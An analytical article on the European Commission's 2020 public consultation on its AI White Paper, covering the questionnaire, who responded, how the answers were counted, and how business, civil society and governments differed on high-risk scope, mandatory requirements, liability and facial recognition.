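# The European Commission's 2020 public consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

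## What the Commission asked and who answered

The European Commission held a public consultation on its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence from 19 February to 14 June 2020. It asked citizens, companies, civil society, universities and public authorities how the EU should promote and regulate artificial intelligence. It received 1,215 completed questionnaires, and more than 1,250 contributions in total, counting papers sent separately. The Commission later drew on these contributions in preparing the EU's AI Act, which it proposed in April 2021.

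A White Paper is a non-binding document in which the Commission sets out policy options before it drafts a law. A public consultation invites anyone with an interest to comment on such options, usually through an online form. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, describe EU consultations as a formal dialogue between policymakers and outside groups at the stage when lobbying is usually most intense. The Commission may depart from the majority view. On its results page for the White Paper (2020), the Commission described this consultation as part of a broader process in which an in-depth analysis of the answers and an impact assessment (a comparison of policy options) would precede any proposal.

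The White Paper grew out of earlier, voluntary rules. In April 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness and privacy. Over 350 organisations tested the accompanying checklist in the second half of that year. In the White Paper, COM(2020) 65, the Commission concluded from their feedback that existing law already reflected some of the requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission also worried about diverging national schemes. Malta had introduced a voluntary certification system for AI, Denmark had a prototype "Data Ethics Seal", and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules at all to a complete ban.

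### The White Paper's regulatory idea

The Commission proposed to put new legal duties only on high-risk applications. An application would count as high-risk if it met two criteria together:

- It operates in a sector where significant risks are likely, given what normally goes on there. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security.
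- Its use within that sector is itself likely to create significant risks. Relevant signs include legal effects on a person or company, a danger of injury, death or significant damage, and effects that people cannot reasonably avoid.

The Commission illustrated the second criterion with a hospital's appointment scheduling system. Healthcare would probably be a listed sector, but a flaw in the scheduling software would not normally pose risks serious enough to justify legislation. The system would therefore meet only the first criterion and fall outside the new rules.

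AI used for recruitment, or in situations affecting workers' rights, was an exception and would always be high-risk, whatever the sector. So would remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance in a public space by checking features such as their faces against a database.

High-risk applications would have to meet a set of mandatory requirements:

- Training data: developers would use data broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to avoid prohibited discrimination.
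- Record-keeping: they would keep records of the data and of how they built and tested the system, and in some cases the data themselves, so that authorities could trace a problematic decision.
- Information: they would state what the system is for, its limits and its expected accuracy. Separately, people would learn when they were dealing with a machine, unless that was obvious.
- Robustness and accuracy: systems would have to produce reproducible results, cope with errors and resist attacks.
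- Human oversight: the form would vary with the use.
- Specific requirements for certain applications, such as remote biometric identification.

The White Paper's examples of human oversight appear in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission ordered for its impact assessment. A person might have to approve a refusal of social security benefits before it took effect, but reviewing a credit card refusal afterwards could be enough. A driverless car might have a stop button, or a built-in rule to stop operating in poor visibility.

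The Commission also suggested a conformity assessment, a check before sale that a high-risk application meets the requirements. According to Agence Europe's *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14* (2020), this could include testing, certification and audits of algorithms and data sets. Other applications would remain under existing law, and their makers could seek a quality label under a voluntary scheme.

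### The questionnaire

The consultation form, *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, has three sections. Most of its questions are ratings from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"), multiple choice, or text boxes, most of which have a limit of 500 characters. The ratings and most of the multiple-choice questions include a "no opinion" option. At the end, respondents could upload a free-form position paper of up to one megabyte. The European Association of Hospital Pharmacists (EAHP) has a blank copy of the form online.

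Section 1, "An ecosystem of excellence", concerned support for AI. Respondents rated 20 items in four groups. The first group covered the White Paper's six main actions, including those on skills, research, small and medium-sized companies, and the public sector's adoption of AI. The other three covered member-state coordination, research centres, and the "digital innovation hubs" meant to advise smaller companies.

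Section 2, "An ecosystem of trust", covered the regulatory options. Respondents first rated six concerns, including that AI may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights or act in ways that nobody can explain. They then chose whether current legislation was sufficient, might have gaps, or needed a new law beside it, and whether new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications. Next, they rated six mandatory requirements. The list differed slightly from the White Paper's because the Commission replaced the item on specific applications with "clear liability and safety rules" and asked about remote biometric identification in a separate question, with answers ranging from no further rules to a complete ban in publicly accessible spaces. The last questions covered voluntary labelling and enforcement. The enforcement options included self-assessment before sale, assessment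 by an outside body, market surveillance (checks by authorities once a product is on the market), and a combination of checks before and after sale.

Section 3 followed a separate Commission report on safety and liability. The Commission asked which risks product safety law should spell out, such as cyber risks or risks to mental health, and whether products that change substantially during their lifetime need a new risk assessment. On compensation, it asked whether to amend the Product Liability Directive, the EU law that makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products. It also asked whether to adapt national liability rules for all AI applications, for specific ones or for none.

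In the online version, only respondents who had just agreed to limit new requirements to high-risk applications were asked whether the two-criteria test was the right way to identify such applications. This is hard to see on the printed form, but European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, explained it in its answering guide, *Public consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020). Any percentage for support of the test therefore describes only respondents who had already accepted that limit.

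### Timetable

The Commission moved the closing date from 19 May 2020 to 31 May, the date on the blank form. By then the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted much of the EU's digital agenda. WiredGov's *EU tech agenda during the coronavirus pandemic* reported that the Commission had postponed its consultation on the Digital Services Act, a planned law on online services, but that the AI consultation was, for the time being, still on track for the end of May. Irina Orssich, who led an AI team in the Commission's digital department, did not foresee a further extension but did not rule one out, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

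On 20 April Agence Europe reported that the deadline had been extended a second time, to 14 June, to give stakeholders more time to respond. The report did not mention the pandemic, though the timing makes a connection likely. The consultation stayed open for nearly 17 weeks instead of the planned 13.

### Who answered

The Commission's summary report divides the 1,215 questionnaires as follows.

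| Type of respondent | Contributions | Share of 1,215 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 406 | 33% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29% |
| Civil society | 160 | 13% |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 | 13% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
| Others | 72 | 6% |

Citizens were the largest single group of respondents. Business made up about 44% of the other 809, more than twice the share of civil society, which here means 129 non-governmental organisations, 22 trade unions and 9 consumer organisations.

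AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from a European electronics industry association, gives the larger total of over 1,250, which includes position papers submitted without a questionnaire. These papers account for the difference between the two totals, a few dozen at most if "over 1,250" is a close figure. Papers attached to a questionnaire do not add to the count. The percentages in the summary report are based only on the questionnaires.

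Respondents largely favoured measures to support AI. Of those who responded, 90% rated work on skills as important or very important, and 88% rated research that way. The lowest share was 64%, for a new "lighthouse" research centre, a world-class institute meant to attract the best scientists. The other 36% may not all have opposed the centre, because they include anyone who gave it a neutral score of 3, as EDRi suggested.

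### How the supporting study counted the written answers

The Commission gave the analysis of the text answers to the team behind the supporting study, made up of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. Renda and colleagues analysed 6,667 answers to the form's 18 text questions. That is about 370 per question, or between five and six per questionnaire, so the typical respondent left most of the text boxes empty.

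The team analysed the position papers separately. According to its methodological annex, 422 respondents had submitted papers, in a total of 462 PDF files. The team removed duplicates, copies of the questionnaire, flyers and academic articles unrelated to the White Paper, and added 13 papers that the Commission passed on in the week before the team's deadline. This left 408 papers for analysis.

Analysts filled in one spreadsheet row for each paper. They answered fixed questions, such as whether the paper's view of the White Paper was broadly positive, broadly negative or unclear. They also summarised the paper in up to four sentences and extracted up to three main arguments, without a list of topics to choose from. Because of the three-argument limit, Renda and colleagues report their figures as minimums. They found that at least 74 papers called the definition of high-risk unclear or in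 need of improvement, a count that excludes any paper that made this point as its fourth argument.

The study's rule can leave out much of a long submission. *Consultation on The White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the response by Godinho, Flores and Marques from the law faculty of Lusófona University in Porto, makes 14 numbered points, on subjects as varied as a charter of AI principles, price-fixing by algorithms and criminal law. At most three of them could count as main arguments under the rule.

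The analysts looked for a position in every paper on only four topics: the definition of AI, costs, institutions and the mandatory requirements. Even on these topics they recorded only explicit statements, which many papers did not contain. Up to 286 of the 408 papers, for example, did not mention the definition of AI. The counts are therefore poor estimates of how many respondents held a view. They are better evidence that some respondents made an argument and, with some caution, of which kinds of organisation made it.

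### How far the answers represent opinion

The respondents were self-selected. Tallberg and colleagues point out that nobody knows the full population of organisations with a stake in AI policy, so there is no way to measure how far the respondents differ from it. In earlier research on EU consultations, some scholars find that the Commission has reduced bias in who takes part, while others find a tilt towards business, especially on technical subjects that attract little public attention. AI was a technical subject, but it was widely discussed. Tallberg and colleagues saw no serious imbalance between types of actor or between countries, apart from a large number of groups based in Belgium, where lobbying organisations keep offices near the EU institutions. They still decline to generalise with confidence beyond the organisations that took part.

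They counted 1,216 contributions, one more than the Commission did, and excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from entities outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Of the remaining 505 organisations, 404 to 419 had answered enough questions to be included in the main statistical models. Respondents could skip questions, so percentages for different questions may be based on different numbers of respondents.

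Some answers were also not independent of one another. EDRi urged people and organisations to respond and pointed them to its guide, which went through the form question by question and suggested answers. Among the White Paper's six actions, EDRi recommended giving the lowest score to partnership with the private sector and to promoting AI in the public sector. It proposed a 5 for every concern except inaccuracy, for which it proposed a 4. It also strongly recommended choosing the option of a complete ban on biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. The Greek organisation Homo Digitalis (2020) sent in its own answers and also took part in EDRi's submission.

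At least one response closely resembles EDRi's guide, which lists as a concern the use of AI in sensitive areas "without democratic oversight, transparency or sufficient evidence to justify the need". The Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants, a Brussels NGO that Tallberg and colleagues quote as a typical non-business respondent, objected to AI in sensitive areas "without adequate democratic oversight, transparency or evidence to justify the need". It is unknown how many others borrowed from the guide. Such coordination is common in consultations and does not make the views insincere, but 50 matching answers are weaker evidence of widespread opinion than 50 written independently. Companies had a similar opportunity, since they could respond both in their own names and through their trade associations.

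The wording of the questions also drew complaints, from opposite directions. Thales, a French aerospace company, wrote that "the emphasis seems to be put more on concerns than on opportunities" and asked for examples of beneficial uses. EDRi called the questions in Section 1 biased toward market, economic and industrial policy. Each had a point about a different section. Section 2 asked respondents to rate six concerns but no benefits, while Section 1 asked how best to promote AI, so anyone who doubted that aim could only give low scores or use a text box. Neither section made respondents weigh one item against another, or against its cost, so they could give everything a 5. The gap between 88% for research and 64% for the lighthouse centre is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

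## Answers on mandatory requirements, high-risk scope and liability

### Concerns about AI

Respondents gave high ratings to the concerns in Section 2 of the form, as they had to the support measures in Section 1. According to the Commission's summary report, 90% rated the risk that AI may breach fundamental rights as an important or very important concern. The figure was 87% for discriminatory outcomes, 82% for dangers to safety and 78% for actions that nobody can explain.

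These ratings measure how serious people considered a risk, not how likely they thought it was. Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, a short notice for the legal journal eucrim, reported that 90% of participants "fear fundamental rights violations through the use of AI". The ratings don't fully support that claim, since someone who thought such violations rare but grave could also have chosen a 5. Asking people what they expect tends to produce lower figures. In a 2020 survey in nine member states by BEUC, a European consumer organisation, between 37% and 51% agreed that AI will lead to unfair discrimination. The sample also differed, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

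The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) breaks down three of the concerns by type of respondent. The table gives the share of each group that rated the concern as important or very important.

| Type of respondent | Safety | Discrimination | Fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized companies | 72% | 76% | 85% |
| Large companies | 83% | 89% | 87% |
| Academic and research institutions | 80% | 91% | 93% |
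| Civil society organisations | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| EU citizens | 73% | 78% | 83% |

The impact assessment gives overall figures of 83% for safety and 89% for discrimination, slightly above those in the summary report. These overall figures are inconsistent with the group figures. Citizens were about a third of all respondents, and only 78% of them rated discrimination as important. Even if every business association, public authority and other respondent missing from the table had rated it as important, the average would still be below 89%.

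The Commission probably used different denominators for the group figures and the totals. If it counted blank and "no opinion" answers in the group figures but left them out of the totals, the groups would look less concerned than respondents as a whole. The figures for smaller companies fit this explanation. Of these companies, 85% rated breaches of fundamental rights as important and none rated them as unimportant, so the other 15% were neutral, had no opinion or gave no answer. The Commission concluded that citizens were "less concerned" about discrimination, but they may just have skipped the question more often. There is better evidence that businesses were less concerned, because Tallberg and colleagues found the same in their own analysis of the organisations' answers.

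### The kind of law respondents wanted

Asked whether existing EU law could deal with these concerns, 42% of respondents wanted new legislation, 33% chose "Current legislation may have some gaps", and 3% considered current legislation fully sufficient. The remaining 22% or so must have chosen "Other" or "No opinion".

In its summary report, the Commission said the 33% thought existing law might need amending, but the option they chose did not mention amendments. A respondent could see gaps in the law and prefer to fill them with guidance or technical standards. So about 75% saw gaps in current law, but fewer than half explicitly supported a new law for AI.

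### The six requirements

Between 83% and 91% of respondents rated each of the six mandatory requirements as important or very important. These shares differ by at most eight percentage points, so they give little indication of which requirements respondents would have put first. Respondents were rating the requirements "of a possible future regulatory framework", so a company that opposed any new law could still answer that accuracy would be important if one were adopted.

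Respondents who rated a requirement as important could still disagree substantially in their written answers about what it should involve. Renda and colleagues collected the recurring objections to two of the requirements, training data and record-keeping, but did not count how many respondents made each one.

Several objections to the training data requirement concerned feasibility:

- It could conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A developer who wants to show that a recruitment system treats ethnic groups equally may need data on applicants' ethnicity, but the GDPR tells companies to collect as little personal data as possible.
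- Nobody can test a system in every possible situation or build a completely unbiased data set.
- Some developers unbalance their data on purpose, for example by adding information on age or gender, because the system then learns better.
- Retraining a global product on European data alone would be uneconomical. It could delay the product in Europe or make it worse.
- The requirement suited systems that learn from labelled examples, and paid too little attention to newer methods such as transfer learning, in which developers adapt a model trained for one task to another.

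The second objection is partly to a stricter duty than the White Paper proposed. The Commission asked for "reasonable" measures and "sufficiently" broad data. But it also wanted the data to cover all relevant scenarios needed to avoid dangerous situations, and a strict authority could read that as a demand for near-complete coverage. The conflict with the GDPR is harder to dismiss, because a developer cannot check for discrimination against a group without some way of knowing who belongs to it.

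Some respondents proposed judging systems by their results instead. Developers would test whether the outputs stay within an acceptable range, and authorities would check this only after launch, which would avoid a backlog of products waiting for approval. But any failure before that check would harm the people affected. The European Commission later warned in its impact assessment that a harmful system could violate rights on a large scale before any authority acted.

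Companies objected to record-keeping requirements on the grounds that AI development is hard to document by conventional means. They develop AI in many rounds, and training a neural network can involve many combinations of settings, data and software versions. For systems already in use, some of the original data sets no longer exist and nobody can recreate them. The argument for records is that without them, an authority may be unable to prove a breach of laws that already apply. For example, to find out whether a recruitment system discriminated against an applicant, the authority has to reconstruct how the system reached its decision.

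### Limiting the law to high-risk applications

Respondents were much more divided over which applications the requirements should cover. While 42.5% agreed that new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications, 30.6% disagreed, and the remaining 27% or so answered "Other" or "No opinion". Among business respondents, 54.6% agreed. If nearly everyone answered the question, that is about 192 of the 352 companies and business associations, and support among all other respondents was about 38%.

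Respondents could answer "no" for different reasons. The question began "If you think that new rules are necessary", so most of those who disagreed probably wanted compulsory requirements for other AI as well. But anyone who wanted no compulsory requirements at all could also naturally have answered "no".

Respondents could disagree and still accept that rules should depend on risk. The European Commission cites a German survey of 500 companies by the technical inspection association TÜV, in which 87% favoured a risk-based approach to regulation. A company with that view could still want light duties for medium-risk systems, which the White Paper did not offer.

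The summary report also puts support for the White Paper's definition of high-risk at 59%. Only 449 respondents answered that question, so the 59% is about 265 of them, or 22% of the 1,215 who completed a questionnaire.

The online form showed the question about the definition only to people who had accepted the high-risk limit, so at most about 516 people (42.5% of 1,215) should have seen it. About half of them, 265, supported the definition. The Commission did not ask most of the other 766 respondents about it, so they should not be counted as opponents.

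#### Criticism of the definition

The definition of high-risk was the most common topic among the main arguments in the position papers. Of the 408 papers, 74 (18%) criticised the definition, and these came from every type of respondent. Some called it too broad and others too narrow.

Many respondents objected to having only two risk levels. Under the White Paper's scheme, an application just above the high-risk threshold would face all the mandatory requirements, while one just below it would face none. According to Renda and colleagues, at least six papers recommended the German Data Ethics Commission's five levels, which depend on how much harm a system could do, regardless of its sector. Six papers are too few to show wide support for five levels in particular.

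Other papers suggested a risk matrix that combines the severity of the possible harm with the degree of human control over the decision. Under this scheme, software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor could face lighter requirements than software that orders treatment by itself, even if a mistake would injure the patient equally badly. Several papers also proposed including the probability of harm.

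Respondents also disagreed about the use of sectors. At least 19 papers called the two-step test inadequate, and at least five argued against a sectoral approach. At least five business associations and large companies preferred to assess each use in its context, but two of the three smaller companies that raised the subject wanted to keep the sectors. Three companies are too few to represent small firms in general, but the preference is understandable, because many small firms could quickly see from a list of sectors that the law did not apply to them, while an assessment in context might require a lawyer.

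The Scottish Government's response to the consultation, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, calls the two-part test for high-risk AI clear and easy to understand, but warns that its simplicity might cause difficulties with some complex uses.

In their papers, several respondents asked the Commission to consider harm to society as well as to individuals, for example to democracy or the environment. The signs of risk listed in the White Paper mostly concern effects on a particular person or company. A system that slightly distorted the news seen by millions of voters might show none of these signs.

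### Checks before and after sale

On enforcement, 62% of respondents favoured a combination of checks before and after sale, 28% wanted an outside body to assess high-risk applications before sale, and 21% wanted the makers to do so. These figures add up to 111%, so some respondents must have chosen more than one option, although the blank form published by EAHP has no instruction allowing this.

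The options also overlapped. A combined system needs a check before sale, which either the maker or an outside body could carry out. A respondent who wanted an outside assessment followed by market surveillance could reasonably have ticked both "a combination" and "external conformity assessment".

The 62% therefore supported checking products at both stages, but did not say who should do the first check. This matters to companies because, if an outside body did it, they would have to pay that body and wait for its decision. The only evidence of which option respondents preferred is that outside assessment led self-assessment by seven points.

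### Product safety

Section 3 of the form covered product safety law, which is meant to keep dangerous products off the market, and liability law, which determines who pays when a product causes harm anyway.

In its impact assessment, the European Commission described two weaknesses in EU safety law, one of which was its coverage of software. The law generally covered software built into a product as a safety component. Except for medical devices, it did not cover stand-alone software or software added to a product after sale.

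The other weakness was that the law assumed products would stay much the same after sale. A substantially modified product normally needs a new conformity assessment, but it was unclear what counted as substantial for a system that keeps learning or receives regular updates. 70% of respondents wanted safety law to consider new risk assessment procedures for products subject to important changes during their lifetime. The form did not define "important changes" either, so the answers do not show whether respondents thought an ordinary software update should trigger a new assessment.

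Respondents also chose which risks the law should spell out, with 78% choosing cyber risks and 48% choosing mental health risks. The impact assessment describes one cyber risk in which an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign so that a driverless car mistakes it for a speed sign.

The 30-point gap is more informative than the small differences between the six requirements, because respondents had to select risks instead of rating each one. But the form had no "none of these" option, so anyone who thought the law already clear enough could only leave the question blank. If the Commission excluded blank answers, both percentages overstate the demand for more detail.

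### Liability

The 1985 Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for physical injury and property damage caused by defective products. The injured person does not have to prove that the producer was at fault, but must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. National laws cover other claims, including those against people other than the producer, and usually combine fault-based and strict liability.

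AI made these rules harder to apply. Suppose a robotic lawnmower injures a child a week after a software update. The Directive did not expressly cover software, so a court might first have to decide whether the update was a product. If a different company had written the update, it might be unclear who the producer was. The family would have to prove that a defect caused the accident, but the companies would hold most of the technical information, and even they might be unable to explain what the machine did.

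Of the respondents, 60.7% supported revising the Directive to better cover the risks of certain AI applications. 63% wanted to adapt national liability rules, either for all AI applications (47%) or for specific ones (16%).

The Commission asked whether to amend the Directive "to better cover the risks" and whether to adapt national rules "to better ensure proper compensation for damage and a fair allocation of liability". Few people would object to those aims, and neither question mentioned strict liability or the burden of proof. A consumer group that wanted easier claims and a manufacturer that wanted its suppliers to share the cost could both answer yes. Most respondents wanted change, but the percentages don't show which changes they wanted.

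The position papers show the disagreement over methods. Liability was a main argument in 52 of them. Renda and colleagues found eight that described existing rules as probably sufficient and at least six that expressed scepticism about strict liability. Nearly all of these came from business associations and large companies. The sceptics argued that strict liability would discourage investment and innovation, and that codes of conduct or guidance would work better.

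Producers already faced strict liability under the Directive, so this argument is most relevant to proposals to extend that liability, for instance to businesses that operate AI systems. A hospital that buys diagnostic software cannot easily inspect or correct it, and might not use it if it had to pay for every error. The proposed alternative, a code of conduct, is weaker because it may prevent some accidents but does not compensate anyone who has been injured.

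Consumer representatives wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show that its product was not defective or that the defect did not cause the damage. Under strict liability, a victim does not need to prove fault but can still lose for lack of evidence about what went wrong inside the system. Reversing the burden addresses this problem, but a company would sometimes have to pay for an accident that its product did not cause, because it could not prove otherwise.

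Many more contributions, from all types of respondent, supported liability rules that vary with risk and apply to other parties as well as the producer. In 2021 the European Commission was considering a similar approach, with strict liability for operators of certain AI systems, possibly with compulsory insurance, and changes to the burden of proof for all other AI.

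## Where companies, civil society and governments disagreed

Business respondents were less worried about AI than other organisations and gave the proposed requirements lower ratings. The most systematic evidence comes from Tallberg and colleagues, who gave two scores to each of the 505 EU organisations in their sample. The concern score is the organisation's average rating, from 1 to 5, of the form's six concerns about AI, and the "regulatory stringency" score is its average rating of the six mandatory requirements. The table shows their estimated average scores for each group.

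| Type of organisation | Number in sample | Concern | Regulatory stringency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO, including consumer organisations | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

The differences between business and the other groups are statistically significant but modest, and even the business average of 4.18 is slightly above "important". Type of organisation explains only 18% to 19% of the variation in scores, so organisations of the same type often disagreed.

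Among the requirements, the gap between academic institutions and businesses was widest for human oversight, which they rated at 4.60 and 4.05 respectively, and narrowest for information about a system's purpose, at 4.49 and 4.26. This may be because oversight can change how a product works, while information mostly has to accompany it. According to Renda and colleagues, some respondents objected that human oversight could do harm where a system must react very fast, for example to avoid an accident.

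Tallberg and colleagues found no clear difference on stringency between technology firms (4.06) and other businesses (4.22). They also describe technology firms as less concerned about AI, but the evidence for this is weak, and a table in their appendix shows the opposite. They found a wider gap between business and other organisations in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, but the result is statistically significant only for concern, not for stringency.

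The sample also leaves out at least 185 or so organisations that answered without identifying themselves, and their views may have differed.

### Whether high ratings mean support for strict law

Tallberg and colleagues treat a higher stringency score as a preference for stricter law. But a company could rate human oversight as very important and still want the requirement to cover very few products, and want to check its own compliance.

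The stringency score would rank the Council of Europe's secretariat as stricter than EDRi, although EDRi wanted several outright bans and the secretariat mostly wanted duties in proportion to risk. The Council of Europe is a 47-country human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its secretariat's *Submission to the Consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020) gave all six requirements a 5, so its score would be 5.0. EDRi's *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave four requirements the top mark and the other two one mark less. EDRi's copy wrongly shows a scale up to 6, but on the form's real scale these marks would average about 4.7.

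The comparison between groups is more reliable, because other answers show the same pattern. Businesses were more likely than other respondents to want new requirements only for high-risk applications. The written submissions show more clearly how strict a law each side wanted, since they discuss which uses the law should cover, who should check them and whether to ban any.

### What industry asked for

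DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for the digital industry, accepted a risk-based law but wanted it to cover only specific uses. It pointed out that the White Paper's test was circular, since an application was high-risk if its use made significant risks likely. The classification would then depend on how the risk was assessed. DIGITALEUROPE wanted this assessment to consider the severity of harm, its probability, and the benefits people would lose if the system were not used.

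It also called for requirements that fit the particular risk. For example, a system that could work worse for some ethnic groups might have to reach a minimum accuracy for each group, while software that predicts collisions on a production line would need safety measures.

DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to remove "immaterial damages" from the definition of risk, because the term could cover anything from data loss to emotional distress. This would have narrowed the law considerably. Loss of privacy and discrimination, which were among civil society's main worries, are also largely immaterial. The request is also hard to reconcile with DIGITALEUROPE's own example of a system that works worse for some ethnic groups.

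Industry groups preferred that companies check their own products. DIGITALEUROPE wanted any new assessments to be self-assessments, limited to cases with a serious risk of significant harm to health and safety. It also suggested voluntary certification of a company's development process, so that each new version of a product would not need a new assessment. In its questionnaire response, the American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU) supported self-assessment before sale, with investigations afterwards where authorities suspected a problem.

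The US Chamber of Commerce, quoted by Renda and colleagues, warned that a new conformity assessment would be a "significant bottleneck" because companies would have to wait for regulators' approval, and smaller ones might avoid high-risk fields or launch their products abroad. This argument has much less force against self-assessment than against approval by an outside body.

Approval before sale can work. DIGITALEUROPE described the EU's system for vehicles, in which a public authority must approve most vehicles before sale, as well established. But software companies release updates far more often than carmakers launch models, so the same system could delay them more. DIGITALEUROPE's objection to duplication was stronger, since a maker of medical devices might have to pass two assessments for one product.

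In a passage quoted by Renda and colleagues, the American AI company OpenAI proposed a governance body with a committee of experts and a permanent secretariat, which could fund continuous measurement and "spot check" activities. It argued that AI crosses borders and that officials, experts and citizens would need regular information about it. Other businesses were more sceptical of new institutions. Across all types of respondent, at least 24 papers supported an EU agency for AI, at least 15 preferred a less formal committee or board, and at least 14 opposed any new body.

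### What civil society asked for

NGOs generally wanted the law to cover more uses, and many wanted to prohibit some of them. In its response, EDRi listed five uses to ban by default:

- deciding who receives essential public services
- predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it
- autonomous lethal weapons
- analysing people's emotions or identity traits
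- indiscriminate biometric surveillance.

For all other uses, EDRi wanted a compulsory human rights impact assessment, with reviews from design to deployment and the power to stop a system that failed. Access Now, another digital rights organisation, also calls for such assessments in its *Submission to the Consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020). As Homo Digitalis summarised its argument, whoever wants to use a system should have to show that it does not violate human rights.

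*European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (Valenti and Beltrà, 2020) is the response of the Open Society European Policy Institute, the EU policy branch of a large philanthropic network. The institute opposed limiting the law to high-risk applications because this would miss important uses, including systems that might later move from one sector to another. It wanted separate rules for the public sector, since states have a duty to protect human rights and provide essential services. It also wanted to require public bodies to list their automated decision systems in a public register, with each system's purpose, logic and developer.

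PICUM, a network of groups supporting undocumented migrants, explained in its *Input to EU Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) why it distrusted technical safeguards. Predictive policing software learns from crime statistics, which partly reflect where the police have looked for crime. If the software sends more officers to areas already heavily policed, they make more arrests there, and the new figures appear to confirm the forecast. Better record-keeping alone would not break this cycle. PICUM also noted that police in Kent, England, had dropped their predictive policing project after five years without evidence that it reduced crime.

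PICUM wanted to prohibit "the use of AI solely for immigration and law enforcement purposes". Read literally, this would also ban fairly harmless tools, such as software that helps officials find duplicate visa applications. PICUM's case is stronger against systems that decide whom the police stop or a state deports.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2020) feared that the Commission was putting competitiveness ahead of fundamental rights. It wanted impact assessments to be more detailed than a choice between high and low risk. In *The European Commission's White Paper On Artificial Intelligence*, the NGO Global Partners Digital (GPD) accepted the high-risk category but wanted it to always include applications that could significantly interfere with human rights.

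Consumer representatives concentrated on liability. Workers' interests received less attention. *What rights matter* (2021), an academic study of the submissions, argues that social rights were marginal compared with issues such as privacy and discrimination. One trade union quoted by Tallberg and colleagues wanted to ban software that makes decisions about workers unless those decisions could be explained.

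Industry and civil society both criticised the White Paper for relying on sectors, which they considered a poor guide to risk. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to assess individual uses so that the law would not cover harmless software in risky sectors, while EDRi wanted to look at rights and outcomes so that the law would cover harmful software in unlisted sectors.

On enforcement, AmCham EU, EDRi, and Valenti and Beltrà all supported a combination of checks before and after sale. But AmCham EU wanted companies to do the first check themselves, while the others wanted independent assessment.

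### Governments and the Council of Europe

The consultation gives little information about governments as a group. Tallberg and colleagues combined public authorities with trade unions and others, so the combined group's score of 4.76 is not a score for governments. The public authorities that responded were also not necessarily national governments.

Some of the best-known national positions were published outside the consultation. Germany's federal government published its comments around the end of June 2020, after the questionnaire had closed. It supported risk-based rules but objected that the two-criteria test would leave out dangerous uses in unlisted sectors.

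In October 2020, 14 member states, including Denmark, France, Spain and Poland, issued a joint paper favouring "soft law", such as self-regulation, voluntary labelling and technical standards, to supplement existing legislation. Germany was not among them. The paper shows that a large group of governments was wary of heavy regulation, but it appeared almost four months after the consultation closed and is not part of the consultation's results.

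The Council of Europe submission is dated 19 June, five days after the deadline. It came from the secretariat, so it does not show what the 47 member governments thought. The secretariat called for a more precise definition of "high-risk". It warned that the Commission's test could miss systems that recommend news or other content, even though such systems can shape public opinion and limit freedom of expression. It also wanted penalties for violations of fundamental values whether or not the application was high-risk.

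The secretariat had an institutional interest in the subject because a Council of Europe committee was already studying a possible legal framework for AI, but its point about recommendation systems does not depend on that interest. The Commission's suggested sectors did not include media, so a recommendation system could fail the first criterion no matter how many people it influenced.

### Remote biometric identification

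Facial recognition in public places divided respondents more sharply than the mandatory requirements did. In the questionnaire, 28% wanted to ban biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces altogether. Another 29.2% wanted no use until the EU had a specific guideline or law. The remaining 43% or so accepted use under certain conditions, wanted other requirements, saw no need for further rules, had no opinion, or gave no answer.

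The first two groups together (57%) opposed use under the rules of the time, but not all of them supported a permanent ban. The second option would have allowed use once the EU had adopted suitable rules, even if only a guideline. The 28% may also partly reflect EDRi's answering guide.

Businesses and NGOs were clearly divided over remote biometric identification in their position papers. Renda and colleagues found 93 papers that mentioned it. At least 19 supported a ban in public spaces, at least seven supported a moratorium, and at least 19 supported allowing it with tight regulation and safeguards. Almost half of the papers in favour of a ban came from NGOs. Only one of the 34 business papers that raised the subject supported a ban.

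Supporters of a ban made two separate arguments. PICUM cited research by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found facial recognition produced more false matches for people of colour. Better technology could reduce this problem. EDRi objected to the surveillance itself, which would turn public spaces into "sites of continuous watching" and threaten freedoms such as assembly and expression. Greater accuracy would not resolve that objection and could strengthen it, because protesters would be easier to identify.

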